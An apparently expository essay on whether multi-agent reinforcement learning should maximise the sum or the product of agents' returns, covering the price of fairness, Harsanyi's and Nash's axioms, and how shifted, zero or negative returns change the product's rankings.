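The two objectives also disagree only if the groups' interests conflict sharply enough. Suppose the four agents still earn 1 from the first arm but now earn c from the second. Their expected return is c + (1 − c)p, and the slope of the log-sum at p = 0 is 4(1 − c)/c − 6, which is zero at c = 0.4 and negative above it. So when c is at least 0.4, both objectives are largest when the learner always pulls the second arm, which the majority prefers.

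### Exploitation or mutual cooperation

In the running game, the sum is largest when one player exploits the other, and the product is largest when both cooperate. To find which payoffs produce this split in general, let R be each player's return when both cooperate. When only one defects, let T (for "temptation") be the defector's return and S (for "sucker's payoff") be the cooperator's. Assume all three are positive. Mutual defection gives each player less than R, so it cannot maximise either objective.

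Mutual cooperation has a larger sum than exploitation when

2R > T + S

and a larger product when

R² > T × S

The first condition implies the second. To see why, expand the squares in

((T + S) / 2)² − T × S = ((T − S) / 2)²

The right side is never negative, so T × S is at most ((T + S)/2)². If 2R exceeds T + S, then R² exceeds ((T + S)/2)² and therefore also T × S.

The converse fails in the running game, where R = 4, T = 10 and S = 1. With these values of T and S, exploitation maximises the sum and mutual cooperation maximises the product whenever R lies between √10, about 3.16, and 5.5. At R = 3, exploitation is best under both objectives, with a sum of 11 and a product of 10, compared with 6 and 9 for mutual cooperation. At R = 6, mutual cooperation is best under both. The width of the range where the objectives differ is (√T − √S)²/2, so it grows as the defector's and the cooperator's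 returns move apart.

Among these outcomes, exploitation can have the largest sum when mutual cooperation has the largest product, but the reverse cannot happen. This comparison does not cover turn-taking, coin tosses, or whether self-interested players would keep cooperating.

Xu and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma includes the first condition, so mutual cooperation is the best of the four outcomes on both objectives in any symmetric two-player game with positive returns that meets their definition. The two objectives can more easily favour different joint behaviour in a game with distinct roles, such as Clean Up, where one agent can clean the river while the others collect apples.

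### How much total return the product can cost

Choosing (C, C) over (D, C) in the running game gives up 3 of the 11 units available, or 27%. Sharing the machine equally gives up 4.5 of 10, or 45%. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis named this proportional loss the "price of fairness" in a 2011 paper of that title. For the product, they proved that

price of fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1) / n

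for n agents, under certain assumptions. Returns are never negative, and the set of achievable returns is convex and bounded and includes its boundary. Every agent also has the same maximum achievable return, although the agents need not be able to reach their maxima together. The bound is 8.6% for two agents and 81% for a hundred.

The loss can reach 81% in a version of the machine example. A hundred jobs share one hour of machine time, and each can earn at most 1. Ten of them earn at a rate of 10 per hour and the other ninety at a rate of 1 per hour. The sum is largest, at 10, when each of the ten fast jobs gets six minutes. The product is largest when each of the hundred jobs gets 36 seconds. Each fast job then earns 0.1 and each slow job 0.01, for a total of 1.9.

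*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) calculates the exact worst case for any number of agents. The 2011 bound is exact if √n is a whole number and slightly too high otherwise:

| Agents | 2011 bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| 25 | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% |

The loss in the machine example is far above 6.7% because the two jobs have different maximum returns, 10 and 1. The paper argues that one can assume equal maxima when returns only express each agent's preferences, because rescaling them then changes nothing important. But the assumption does matter when returns measure something comparable across agents, such as money, minutes of delay or years of life.

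With unequal maxima, a simple argument still limits the loss. Let V* be the outcome with the largest product. In a convex set, V* meets the condition for proportional fairness, which rearranges to

V_1 / V*_1 + ... + V_n / V*_n ≤ n

for every achievable outcome V. Choose V to be an outcome that gives agent i its maximum, M_i. No term on the left is negative, so M_i / V*_i is at most n, and agent i gets at least M_i / n under V*. Adding this up over the agents shows that the total is at least 1/n of the largest possible total. The loss is therefore at most one half for two agents and at most 99% for a hundred.

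Losses can come close to these limits. For two agents with maxima of 10 and 1, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives a worst-case loss of 45%, which equals the loss in the machine example. With maxima of 100 and 1, the worst-case loss is 49.5%. In larger groups, it is largest when one agent has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones.

The convexity assumption matters just as much. Both players in the running game have a maximum of 10, but the loss is 27% instead of at most 6.7% because the four separate outcomes don't form a convex set. For non-convex sets, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even with two agents. For example, if R = 11, T = 100 and S = 1, mutual cooperation has a larger product than one player defecting alone (121 against 100) but a much smaller total (22 against 101).

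A central controller like the one Ju and colleagues study can choose from a convex set of expected returns. This is because each agent's expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the controller can achieve any average of two achievable sets of frequencies. Agents that act independently may not be able to achieve every such average.

The price of fairness measures only the total return lost by maximising the product instead of the sum. Maximising the sum can make returns much less even while raising the total only slightly. Suppose that two jobs share an hour, that they earn 1.01 and 1 per hour of running time, and that each can earn at most 1. The sum is largest when the first job runs until it reaches its maximum, which leaves the second with about 0.01. The product is largest when each job runs for half an hour. Compared with this equal split,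 maximising the sum raises the total by about half a percent, from 1.005 to 1.01, but reduces the second job's return by 98%.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports a similar contrast among trained agents in Clean Up. The paper compares many configurations after training and identifies the best on each measure. The configuration with the highest total return collected 1,405 apples and had a geometric mean of 65. The one with the highest geometric mean, 270, collected 1,353 apples. An equal split of 1,353 apples among five agents would give each about 271, so the second group shared its harvest almost evenly. The difference of 52 apples between the totals is small compared with the paper's uncertainty of 316 for the first total.

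The reduction in total return was clearer in Escape Room, another of the paper's games. With seven agents, the setting that scored best on the product reached 72% of the optimal total. Another setting reached a higher total but left its poorest agent with a loss.

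## What are the arguments for adding and for multiplying?

In the running game, the sum is largest when one player exploits the other and the product is largest when both cooperate, but this doesn't show which outcome a designer should want. Economists have approached that question by listing axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable ranking of outcomes should meet, and then proving that only one formula meets them all. Such proofs exist for both the sum and the product. Because the two formulas can rank outcomes differently, anyone who accepts all the axioms behind one has to reject at least one axiom behind the other.

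### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, they took it for granted that welfare should be summed. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), gave an argument for that step. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

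- Individual rationality: each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Some scale gives every outcome a number, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average.
- Social rationality: society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, on a scale of its own.
- Pareto: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

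Let U_i(p) be person i's expected utility from lottery p, and W(p) society's. The premises imply that

W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + ... + a_n U_n(p) + b

where every weight a_i is positive.

The proof first uses Pareto to show that W depends only on the list of individual expected utilities, since everyone is indifferent between two lotteries with the same list. If a fair coin then decides between any two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its two original values, and by social rationality society's value is halfway too. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with any other odds, so W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

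The argument also applies to the running game. Suppose that returns are utilities and that society doesn't care which player gets which return, so (10, 1) and (1, 10) are equally good. By social rationality, a coin toss between them is as good as either. The toss gives each player an expected return of 5.5, which both prefer to the 4 they get from mutual cooperation, so by the Pareto condition society does too. Society must therefore rank (D, C) above (C, C). A designer who prefers (C, C) has to reject one of the premises.

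Individual rationality is the easiest premise to grant for learning agents, since V_i is already an expected value. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure how well off anyone is. Someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing has a utility scale on which the first $500 adds more than the second. This could be because the first $500 does more good, or because the person dislikes risk. Ranking lotteries by exp(U) gives the same order as ranking them by U, because exp(U) rises whenever U does. If exp(U) measured welfare, adding the U's would amount to multiplying welfare. Mongin and Pivato reply that Sen's point shows only that U might not measure welfare, and that further axioms could establish that it does. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding question is whether a return of 10 is ten times as good as a return of 1 for whoever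 the agent represents.

The Pareto premise depends on everyone using the same probabilities. If two people back different horses and each thinks their own has a 60% chance of winning, both expect to gain from an even bet, although one can win only what the other loses. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". He proved in 1995 that if people have different utilities and form their own probabilities, the premises are generally consistent only if those probabilities are identical. A designer who estimates every agent's return in the same simulator avoids the problem.

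Together, the three premises imply a weighted sum of V_1, ..., V_n, but not necessarily the plain sum V_1 + ... + V_n, because the weights can differ. The weights also depend on the units. If we multiply player 2's utilities by ten, we must divide player 2's weight by ten to keep the ranking the same. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the scales so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that the premises don't justify this choice.

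Harsanyi had another argument that does produce equal weights. In it, an impartial observer has an equal chance of being any member of the group, so the observer's expected utility is the group's average, 5.5 at (D, C) and 4 at (C, C). John Rawls rejected the equal probabilities and argued that someone in this position should judge outcomes by the worst-off member. Simon Grant and colleagues made a smaller change in 2010, letting the observer treat uncertainty about which member they will be differently from ordinary risk. Welfare then has the form f_1(U_1) + ... + f_n(U_n), where each f_i is an increasing function. If every f_i is the logarithm, this is the log-sum, so an observer with that degree of caution about ending up as the exploited player would maximise the product.

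### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond argued against social rationality in 1967. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the government is indifferent between A having the good and B having it, social rationality requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing the coin. Diamond objected that only the toss gives B a "fair shake". The sum of expected returns is 1 under both policies, but the product of expected returns is 0 without the toss and 0.25 with it. In the running game, replacing (D, C) with a coin toss between (D, C) and (C, D) leaves the sum at 11 but raises the product of expected returns from 10 to 30.25.

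Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since Diamond's example is a test of whether those standards suit society. Harsanyi also argued that an official coin toss is no fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which has already determined who is born as A and who as B.

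For artificial agents, the strength of this reply depends on how the designer assigns roles. If the designer randomly chooses who will exploit whom before each episode, both agents already have an expected return of 5.5 under a policy that always ends in exploitation. If the same agent is exploited every time, there was no lottery to support the reply. Sen also reversed Harsanyi's example, arguing that someone who maximises the sum should be indifferent to a technology that randomly reshuffles everyone's genes after birth, but few people would be.

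Another objection to Diamond is that if one toss is fair, society should want to toss again as soon as A wins, and so never reach a decision. Epstein and Segal respond that A and B no longer have equal claims once A has won. In their example, which uses the product, two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and can share two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

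Suppose person 1 wins the toss. If society recalculates the product from scratch, it will break the plan and give all the money to person 2, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. To keep to the plan, it has to take into account that person 2 had an equal chance of winning. A designer who maximises the product of expected returns faces the same problem if they recalculate partway through an episode.

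Epstein and Segal replace social rationality with two other conditions. The first contradicts social rationality by requiring that if two options are equally good for society but people disagree about which is better, a coin toss between them is strictly better than either. The second is a weaker version of social rationality, requiring that if two options are equally good, swapping their probabilities in a lottery between them doesn't change welfare. Along with Pareto and continuity, these conditions make welfare a quadratic function of utilities that favours balance. The product meets them for two agents with positive returns, but for three it violates the second condition. For example, the returns (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8, but giving the first option probability 1/4 yields a product of expected returns of about 10.7, while giving it 3/4 yields about 10.2. Diamond's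 objection therefore allows the product as a measure of welfare in some cases, but doesn't single it out.

### Nash's bargaining axioms

Nash started from a different problem. Two people can both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones, and each has a return, d_1 or d_2, that they get if they fail to agree. Assume that they can randomise between agreements, so the achievable returns form a convex set. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list the four conditions that lead to the product:

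- Pareto optimality: no other available agreement Pareto-dominates the chosen one.
- Impartiality: the labels "1" and "2" don't matter.
- Invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one person's utility doesn't change which agreement is chosen.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice.

Only one rule meets all four, which is to maximise (V_1 − d_1) × (V_2 − d_2).

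A game from Stastny and colleagues shows how the conditions work together. Two agents each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. The sum of returns is largest at (4, 1), and the smaller return is largest at (2, 2). The product is 4 at both, but a coin toss between them gives expected returns of (3, 1.5), with a product of 4.5. Doubling agent 2's payoffs shows why Nash's conditions select the toss. The agreements become (4, 2) and (2, 4), which are mirror images, so impartiality and Pareto optimality select the midpoint, (3, 3). By invariance, the doubling doesn't affect the choice, so halving agent 2's return gives the solution to the original game, (3, 1.5).

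Most bargaining problems don't become symmetric when we change the units, so the argument also needs independence. Suppose we set the disagreement returns to zero and choose units so that the product is largest at (1, 1). By the condition for proportional fairness, no achievable pair of returns then adds up to more than 2. We can enlarge the set to include every pair of non-negative returns that adds up to at most 2. This larger set is symmetric, so the other conditions imply that the choice is (1, 1). When we remove the extra pairs, (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it is still the choice.

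Critics have mostly objected to independence. Suppose two agents can split 10 units in any way, or throw some away, and Nash's solution gives (5, 5). If a new rule then caps agent 2's share at 5, Nash's solution stays at (5, 5), although agent 2 now gets its maximum and agent 1 gets only half of its own. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each agent should instead get the same fraction of its maximum gain, which here gives about (6.67, 3.33).

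Maximizing the product can also make an agent worse off when the available payoffs improve. If (C, D) in the running game paid (2, 10) instead of (1, 10), its product would be 20, which is higher than that of (C, C). The agents would then choose (C, D), and player 1's return would drop from 4 to 2. Stastny and colleagues list this as a failing of the sum as well.

### From bargains to policies

Nash's conditions select a single agreement for two people. Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem of 1979 concerns a ranking of all outcomes for a whole society, and Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to learning. In their setting, a central controller follows one policy and each of n agents has its own reward function. They look for a measure W that scores every policy under any set of reward functions, and they require four things of it:

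- Pareto: if one policy Pareto-dominates another, it scores higher.
- Anonymity: swapping the agents' reward functions doesn't change a policy's score.
- Continuity: if policy 2 scores between policies 1 and 3, some mixture of 1 and 3 scores the same as policy 2. The mixture averages how often each policy takes each action in each state.
- Independence with neutrality: only the ratios of returns matter. If moving from one policy to another multiplies each agent's return by the same factor as a move between two other policies does, perhaps under different rewards, W must judge both moves alike.

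With two agents and positive returns, the condition on ratios is nearly enough by itself to give the product. Agent 1's return is twice as high in (8, 2) as in (4, 4), and agent 2's is half as high. The ratios are the same between (4, 4) and (2, 8), so if (8, 2) were better than (4, 4), then (4, 4) would have to be better than (2, 8). But anonymity makes (2, 8) exactly as good as (8, 2), which is a contradiction. Assuming that (8, 2) is worse leads to the same contradiction, so (8, 2) and (4, 4) must be equally good. The same argument shows that any pair is as good as the pair with the same product in which both agents get equal returns. Pareto then ranks these equal-return pairs by size.

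Mandal and Gan's general result (Theorem 5) is that if every state has at least four actions, any W that meets the four axioms is an increasing function of the product of expected returns. The log-sum and the geometric mean therefore qualify too.

The proof first converts W into a ranking of lists of returns, using problems in which one action always pays the amounts on one list and another action always pays the amounts on a second list. For each list, Mandal and Gan find a number t such that W ranks (t, ..., t) level with the list. Pareto guarantees that the list lies between a lower and a higher equal list, and continuity supplies the point in between. This t is the "equally distributed equivalent" that Atkinson used to measure inequality. The condition on ratios then implies that multiplying each agent's returns by its own constant never reverses a comparison. By a lemma that Dale Osborne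 published in 1976, t must be an increasing function of

x_1^c_1 × ... × x_n^c_n

where x_i is agent i's return, and anonymity makes all the exponents equal. A designer who thinks that some agents have stronger claims could drop anonymity and keep different exponents. The proof needs four actions because it compares two lists while also using a lower and a higher equal list.

The sum meets the other three axioms but fails the condition on ratios, as does a generalised Gini function with suitable weights. The minimum fails the condition on ratios and also fails Pareto, because it stays at 1 when returns rise from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The case for the product over the sum therefore depends on whether only ratios should matter.

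### Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten

The running game shows what this condition assumes. Suppose we multiply all of player 2's payoffs by 10:

| Joint policy | V_1 | V_2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 4 | 40 | 44 | 160 | 4 |
| (D, C) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| (C, D) | 1 | 100 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| (D, D) | 2 | 20 | 22 | 40 | 2 |

Every product is ten times what it was, so (C, C) still has the largest. The two exploitative outcomes used to have equal sums, but (C, D), in which player 2 exploits player 1, now has a much larger sum than (D, C). The outcome with the largest minimum changes from (C, C) to (D, C), in which player 1 instead exploits player 2.

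Ignoring units makes sense when they are arbitrary, as the units of reward in reinforcement learning often are. Multiplying an agent's rewards by 10 doesn't change which policies are best for that agent, so we can't tell from its preferences which scale is correct. If different companies own the agents and report their rewards, maximising the sum also gives each company a reason to inflate its numbers. Maximising the product removes this incentive, although a company can still gain by misreporting the ratios between its agent's returns. For example, if player 2's owner claimed that (C, C) was worth 2 instead of 4 in the original game, the product for (C, C) would fall from 16 to 8, below the 10 of the exploitative outcomes.

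But if player 2 really has ten times as much at stake, ignoring units discards that information. Suppose one policy gives two patients 2 and 100 days of healthy life, and another gives them 1 and 200. Both products are 200, so a designer who maximises the product is indifferent between them, even though the first policy gives one patient one more day and the other 100 fewer. A designer who maximises the sum prefers the second policy, which gives 201 days in total rather than 102.

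The larger payoffs might instead mean that player 2 represents ten people who each receive the original amounts. If they are counted as ten separate agents, (C, D) now has the higher product, at 10^10, or 10 billion, compared with 4^11, or about 4 million, at (C, C). The designer therefore has to decide who counts as an agent before using the product to compare outcomes.

Stastny and colleagues note that people usually defend invariance to units by assuming that one person's utility can't be compared with another's. The sum requires such comparisons. Many economists reject them, but in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness to argue that they are legitimate. The sum needs only a common unit, since adding a constant to one agent's returns doesn't change how the sum ranks outcomes. The product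 needs a meaningful zero for each agent, but no common unit.

Invariance to units doesn't lead to the product on its own, either. A designer could use what economists call relative utilitarianism, which rescales each agent's returns so that the worst available outcome is 0 and the best is 1, then adds them up. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 10 then has no effect, but the exploitative outcomes still score highest, at 1 against 0.67 for (C, C). This method violates independence. In the original game, adding an outcome that pays player 2 a return of 19 would double the range of player 2's returns, from 9 to 18. Each unit of player 2's return would then count half as much, which would break the tie between (D, C) and (C, D) even though neither outcome had changed.

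### What the product guarantees each agent

Besides the axioms, another argument for the product is that maximising it guarantees each agent a minimum return. Mandal and Gan's Theorem 6 shows that each agent gets at least 1/n of its return under the max-min policy, which maximises the lowest return, provided that this lowest return is above zero. The proof uses the same inequality that limited the price of fairness. That inequality also gives the stronger result that each agent gets at least 1/n of its return under any other policy, including the one that maximises its own return.

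Mandal and Gan also show that the bound cannot be improved. In a two-agent version of their example, action a gives 0.0001 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, while action b gives 0.01 to each. The max-min policy always takes b. The product is largest when the controller takes each action half the time, which gives agent 1 about 0.005 and agent 2 about 0.505. Compared with the max-min policy, this cuts agent 1's return by almost half and raises agent 2's about fiftyfold. The guarantee is weak in large groups, where 1/n is small, but maximising the sum doesn't guarantee an agent anything.

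Multiplying has stronger guarantees when dividing goods. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) starts with goods that people can split, where each person's value is proportional to the amount received. Maximising the product of these values then gives the same result as a market in which everyone has the same budget and prices adjust until everything sells. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because everyone could have afforded it.

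When goods are indivisible, some envy may be unavoidable, as when two heirs both want the same painting. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if each person's value for a bundle is the sum of its items' values, an allocation that maximises the product of people's values is Pareto-optimal and "envy-free up to one good". This means that one person may envy another, but removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. If no single removal would end it, moving a suitable item from the envied person to the envious one would raise the product.

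A user of Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, reported that its algorithm gave three items to one person and one to each of two others, though all three people valued the five items equally. If each item counts as 1, that division has a product of 3, while giving out two, two and one has a product of 4. The site switched to maximising the product in 2016.

Caragiannis and colleagues also compare each person's bundle with their maximin share, which is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into n bundles, one per person, and receiving the worst one. Maximising the product guarantees everyone at least 2 / (1 + √(4n − 3)) of that share, which is about 62% for two people and 50% for three. In 1,281 real cases from Spliddit, maximising the product gave everyone their full share more than 95% of the time, and nobody got less than three quarters of it.

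These results don't transfer directly to games. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's bundle, but a game may have no bundles to swap, because each agent's return depends on what everyone does. Caragiannis and colleagues mention later work by Vincent Conitzer and others on public decisions, where one choice affects everybody, as a game's joint policy does. Maximising the product still has attractive properties for public decisions, but they are weaker.

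The closest equivalent in the running game is to ask whether a player would rather have the other's role. Neither player would at (C, C). But if mutual cooperation paid only 3 each, exploitation would have the largest product. The exploited player would get 1 and would much rather have the other role, and there would be no single item whose removal could end the envy. Even the guarantee that each player gets at least half of their best return of 10 would fail, because the four outcomes don't form a convex set. A central controller that can toss a coin between the two exploitative outcomes restores that guarantee by giving each player an expected return of 5.5.

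## What happens to the product when returns are shifted, zero or negative?

Multiplying one agent's returns by ten leaves the product's ranking of outcomes unchanged, but adding ten to them can reverse it. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero for each agent, a return that counts as gaining nothing, and few reward functions come with one. A designer who gives a delivery robot +1 per parcel and −0.01 per second of delay chooses those rewards to encourage certain behaviour, without considering what total would mean the robot's owner had gained nothing.

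### Adding a constant to every return

Suppose we add a constant c to every payoff in the running game. Every sum rises by 2c, so the exploitative outcomes keep their lead of 3 over mutual cooperation. The products become

(C, C): (4 + c)² = 16 + 8c + c²

(D, C): (10 + c)(1 + c) = 10 + 11c + c²

The product for mutual cooperation exceeds the product for exploitation by 6 − 3c, so it is larger only if c is below 2. At c = 2 both products are 36, and at c = 3 exploitation gives 52 and mutual cooperation gives 49. The shift doesn't change the difference between any two outcomes for either player, so neither has a new reason to act differently.

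With γ = 0.9, a subsidy of 0.2 a day adds 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 to each of the two fishing boats' returns. If both boats received a slightly larger subsidy regardless of their actions, exploitation would have the largest product of returns.

With two agents, the shifted product is

(V_1 + c)(V_2 + c) = V_1 × V_2 + c(V_1 + V_2) + c²

so c acts as a weight on the sum. Mutual cooperation is ahead by 6 on the product and behind by 3 on the sum, which is why the ranking flips at 6/3 = 2. A designer can use the same division to check how far the zero point can move before the best outcome changes.

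For any number of agents, we can expand the logarithm when c is large compared with the returns:

log(c + V_i) = log c + V_i / c − V_i² / (2c²) + ...

Let S be the sum of the returns and Q the sum of their squares. Adding up the n expansions, subtracting the constant n log c and multiplying by c gives

S − Q / (2c) + ...

As c grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the ranking approaches the sum's. When returns are not negative, the exact score lies between S − Q/(2c) and S, so an outcome whose sum is larger by Δ ranks first once c exceeds Q/(2Δ), where Q is that outcome's own. For (D, C) against (C, C), this guarantees the flip by c = 101/6, or about 17, although it happens at c = 2. If two outcomes have the same sum, the one with the smaller Q, which is the more even split, still ranks first.

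Adding a constant to every agent's return changes how the product weighs the agents, because the product responds to percentage differences. Adding 100 to both returns turns (10, 1) into (110, 101), a nearly equal split in percentage terms. The poorer agent's marginal weight falls from ten times the richer agent's to about 1.09 times.

Adding a constant to one agent's returns can also hurt that agent. If only player 1's payoffs rise by c, the product is 16 + 4c for (C, C) and 10 + 10c for (C, D), where player 2 exploits player 1. Above c = 1, (C, D) has the largest product. The constant raises player 1's return in every outcome, so a given loss is a smaller fraction of that return and reduces the product by a smaller proportion.

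Adding a constant to returns doesn't change how the sum ranks policies, but adding a constant to rewards can. If one policy earns 5 in 10 steps and another earns 4 in 20 steps, a bonus of 0.2 per step raises the totals to 7 and 8, so the second policy now ranks higher. With discounting and no final step, or with episodes of fixed length, every policy receives the same total bonus and the ranking doesn't change.

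### Negative returns and zeros

When returns can be negative, a higher product no longer reliably indicates a better outcome. Returns of (−2, −3) have a product of 6, while (2, 2) has a product of 4, and making both agents in the first pair worse off would raise their product further. If only one return is negative, helping the other agent lowers the product, from −5 for (−1, 5) to −10 for (−1, 10). The problem is easier to notice with the log-sum, which is undefined here because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

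Negative returns occur in standard test games, such as the Coin Game, which Stastny and colleagues use. A red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 if a coin of its own colour is taken by the other player. Suppose that both colours are equally common and that each player wins half the races for coins they both want. If both players take only their own colour, each expects 0.5 per coin. If both take everything, each expects zero. If one takes everything and the other takes only its own colour, the first expects 0.75 per coin and the second expects −0.25.

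The product is zero whenever one agent's return is zero, so it can't rank such outcomes against one another. When three heirs divide two paintings, at least one heir gets nothing, so the product is zero whether one heir gets both paintings or two heirs get one each.

To handle this case, Caragiannis and colleagues first find a largest set of people who can all get positive utility at once, then maximise the product within that set. The paintings therefore go to two different heirs. Several sets may tie for largest, and the guarantees about envy and Pareto optimality hold whichever one the algorithm uses. People outside the set get nothing, but if one of them envies someone, removing a particular item from that person's bundle would end the envy. Otherwise, the envious person could be given an item from the bundle without reducing anyone else to zero, and the set would not have been the largest.

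The same rule works for games with no negative returns, and it is simpler if a central controller can randomise. By choosing among policies at random, the controller can give a positive expected return to every agent that gets a positive return under at least one of them, so it has to leave out only the agents that get zero under every policy. Without randomisation, the rule may not determine which agent to help, as when the only outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 1).

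### How learning papers keep the logarithm defined

Ju and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every return is positive. In their model, an episode has H steps and every observed reward is between ε/H and 1 for some positive ε, so every return is at least ε. This assumption leaves the objective unchanged but excludes many environments, including Clean Up, where an agent that only cleans the river receives no reward. A designer could meet the assumption by adding ε/H to every reward, but that would shift every return by ε. Raising only the rewards below ε/H to that value would hide any differences among them.

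The floor ε also affects Ju and colleagues' bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during training. For the log-sum, the bound is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the floor doubles it. Near zero the logarithm is so steep that a small error in estimating a return can greatly change the objective. Maximising the minimum does not need the floor. When the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, they subtract a margin for uncertainty from the estimated rewards. This could push an estimated return below zero even if the true return is positive, so they assume that the estimated returns also stay above ε.

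A more common fix is to add a constant inside the objective. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) applies the α-fair function to ν + V_i instead of V_i, with ν = 0.1 in all its experiments. When α = 1, this gives the log-sum with every return shifted by 0.1, although the paper describes it as the ordinary log-sum. The shift makes little difference in the running game, but it makes the objective noticeably more like the sum when returns are around 0.1 or less.

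The constant ν also caps each agent's marginal weight at α = 1. An agent with a return of 0.001 would have a weight of 1,000 without ν, but about 9.9 with ν = 0.1. A larger ν therefore makes training steadier but protects the poorest agent less. The paper's guarantee that each update improves the objective depends on a penalty for changing the policy, and part of that penalty grows as 1/ν² at α = 1. Cutting ν from 0.1 to 0.01 would make that part a hundred times larger. The practical algorithms avoid calculating the penalty by limiting the size of each update directly.

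The theory assumes positive rewards, which the paper lists as a limitation. The networks that estimate returns end in a softplus function, log(1 + e^x), which keeps the estimates positive even when the true return is negative.

In their earlier paper on altruism, Xu and colleagues instead subtract the lowest payoff that any player can get from each player's payoff, then take the logarithm. Adding the same amount to every payoff then has no effect, because the lowest payoff rises by that amount too. But the player with the lowest payoff always ends up at zero, where the logarithm is undefined. In the running game, subtracting 1 from every payoff turns (D, C) into (9, 0), which ranks below mutual defection at (1, 1). The theorem that follows this definition avoids the problem by assuming positive payoffs and leaving out the subtraction, so it applies to a different objective.

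Subtracting the lowest payoff also makes the ranking depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose the two boats could also ram each other, leaving each with a return of −3. Subtracting −3 adds 3 to every payoff, so exploitation now ranks above mutual cooperation, with a product of 52 compared with 49.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, add a much smaller constant, 10⁻⁶, to each agent's utility before taking the logarithm:

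log(z_1 + 10⁻⁶) + ... + log(z_n + 10⁻⁶)

where z_i is agent i's utility. The constant looks negligible, and it is if every agent already has a reasonable amount. But lifting one agent from 0 to 1 raises the objective by

log(1 + 10⁻⁶) − log(10⁻⁶) ≈ 13.8

which is as much as multiplying another agent's utility by about a million. With 10⁻³ the figure would be about a thousand, and with 10⁻⁹ about a billion. The designer has therefore chosen an exchange rate between helping someone who has nothing and helping everyone else, probably without meaning to.

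In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, a central allocator gives two resources per step to two of ten agents. Its reward is mostly the change in welfare, which is the log-sum in some runs. An agent's first resource raises the log-sum by about 13.1 if it is worth 0.5 to that agent and by about 13.8 if it is worth 1. At the start of an episode, the allocator therefore gains far more from giving a resource to an agent that has none than from finding the agent that values it most.

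The table gives the product in the running game after each change:

| Change to every payoff | (C, C) | (D, C) | (D, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Add 10⁻⁶ | about 16 | about 10 | about 4 |
| Add 0.1 | 16.81 | 11.11 | 4.41 |
| Add 3 | 49 | 52 | 25 |
| Subtract 1, the lowest payoff | 9 | 0 | 1 |

If the constant added to each return is tiny, maximising the log-sum is nearly the same as applying Caragiannis and colleagues' rule. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, each agent at zero contributes log(10⁻⁶), or about −13.8, so the ranking usually depends first on how many agents get nothing and then on the product of the other returns. There are exceptions because a zero return no longer makes the whole product zero. The exact product ranks (0.001, 0.001) above (0, 10). Adding 10⁻⁶ to each return reverses that order, making the product for (0, 10) about ten times larger, but adding 10⁻⁹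 instead preserves it. As the constant grows, the ranking approaches that of the sum. A paper that reports results for "Nash welfare" should therefore also report the constant and the typical size of the returns.

### Choosing a zero point for a reason

Unlike these constants, Nash's bargaining solution accounts for what the agents could get without one another. It multiplies the agents' gains over the disagreement point, their returns d_1, ..., d_n if they fail to agree, and rules out any outcome that leaves an agent below its d_i. Adding 3 to all of agent 1's returns also raises d_1 by 3, so the agent's gain stays the same. Garrido-Merchán notes that the designer has to specify each d_i but usually leaves it implicit. A designer who multiplies raw returns in effect sets every d_i to zero.

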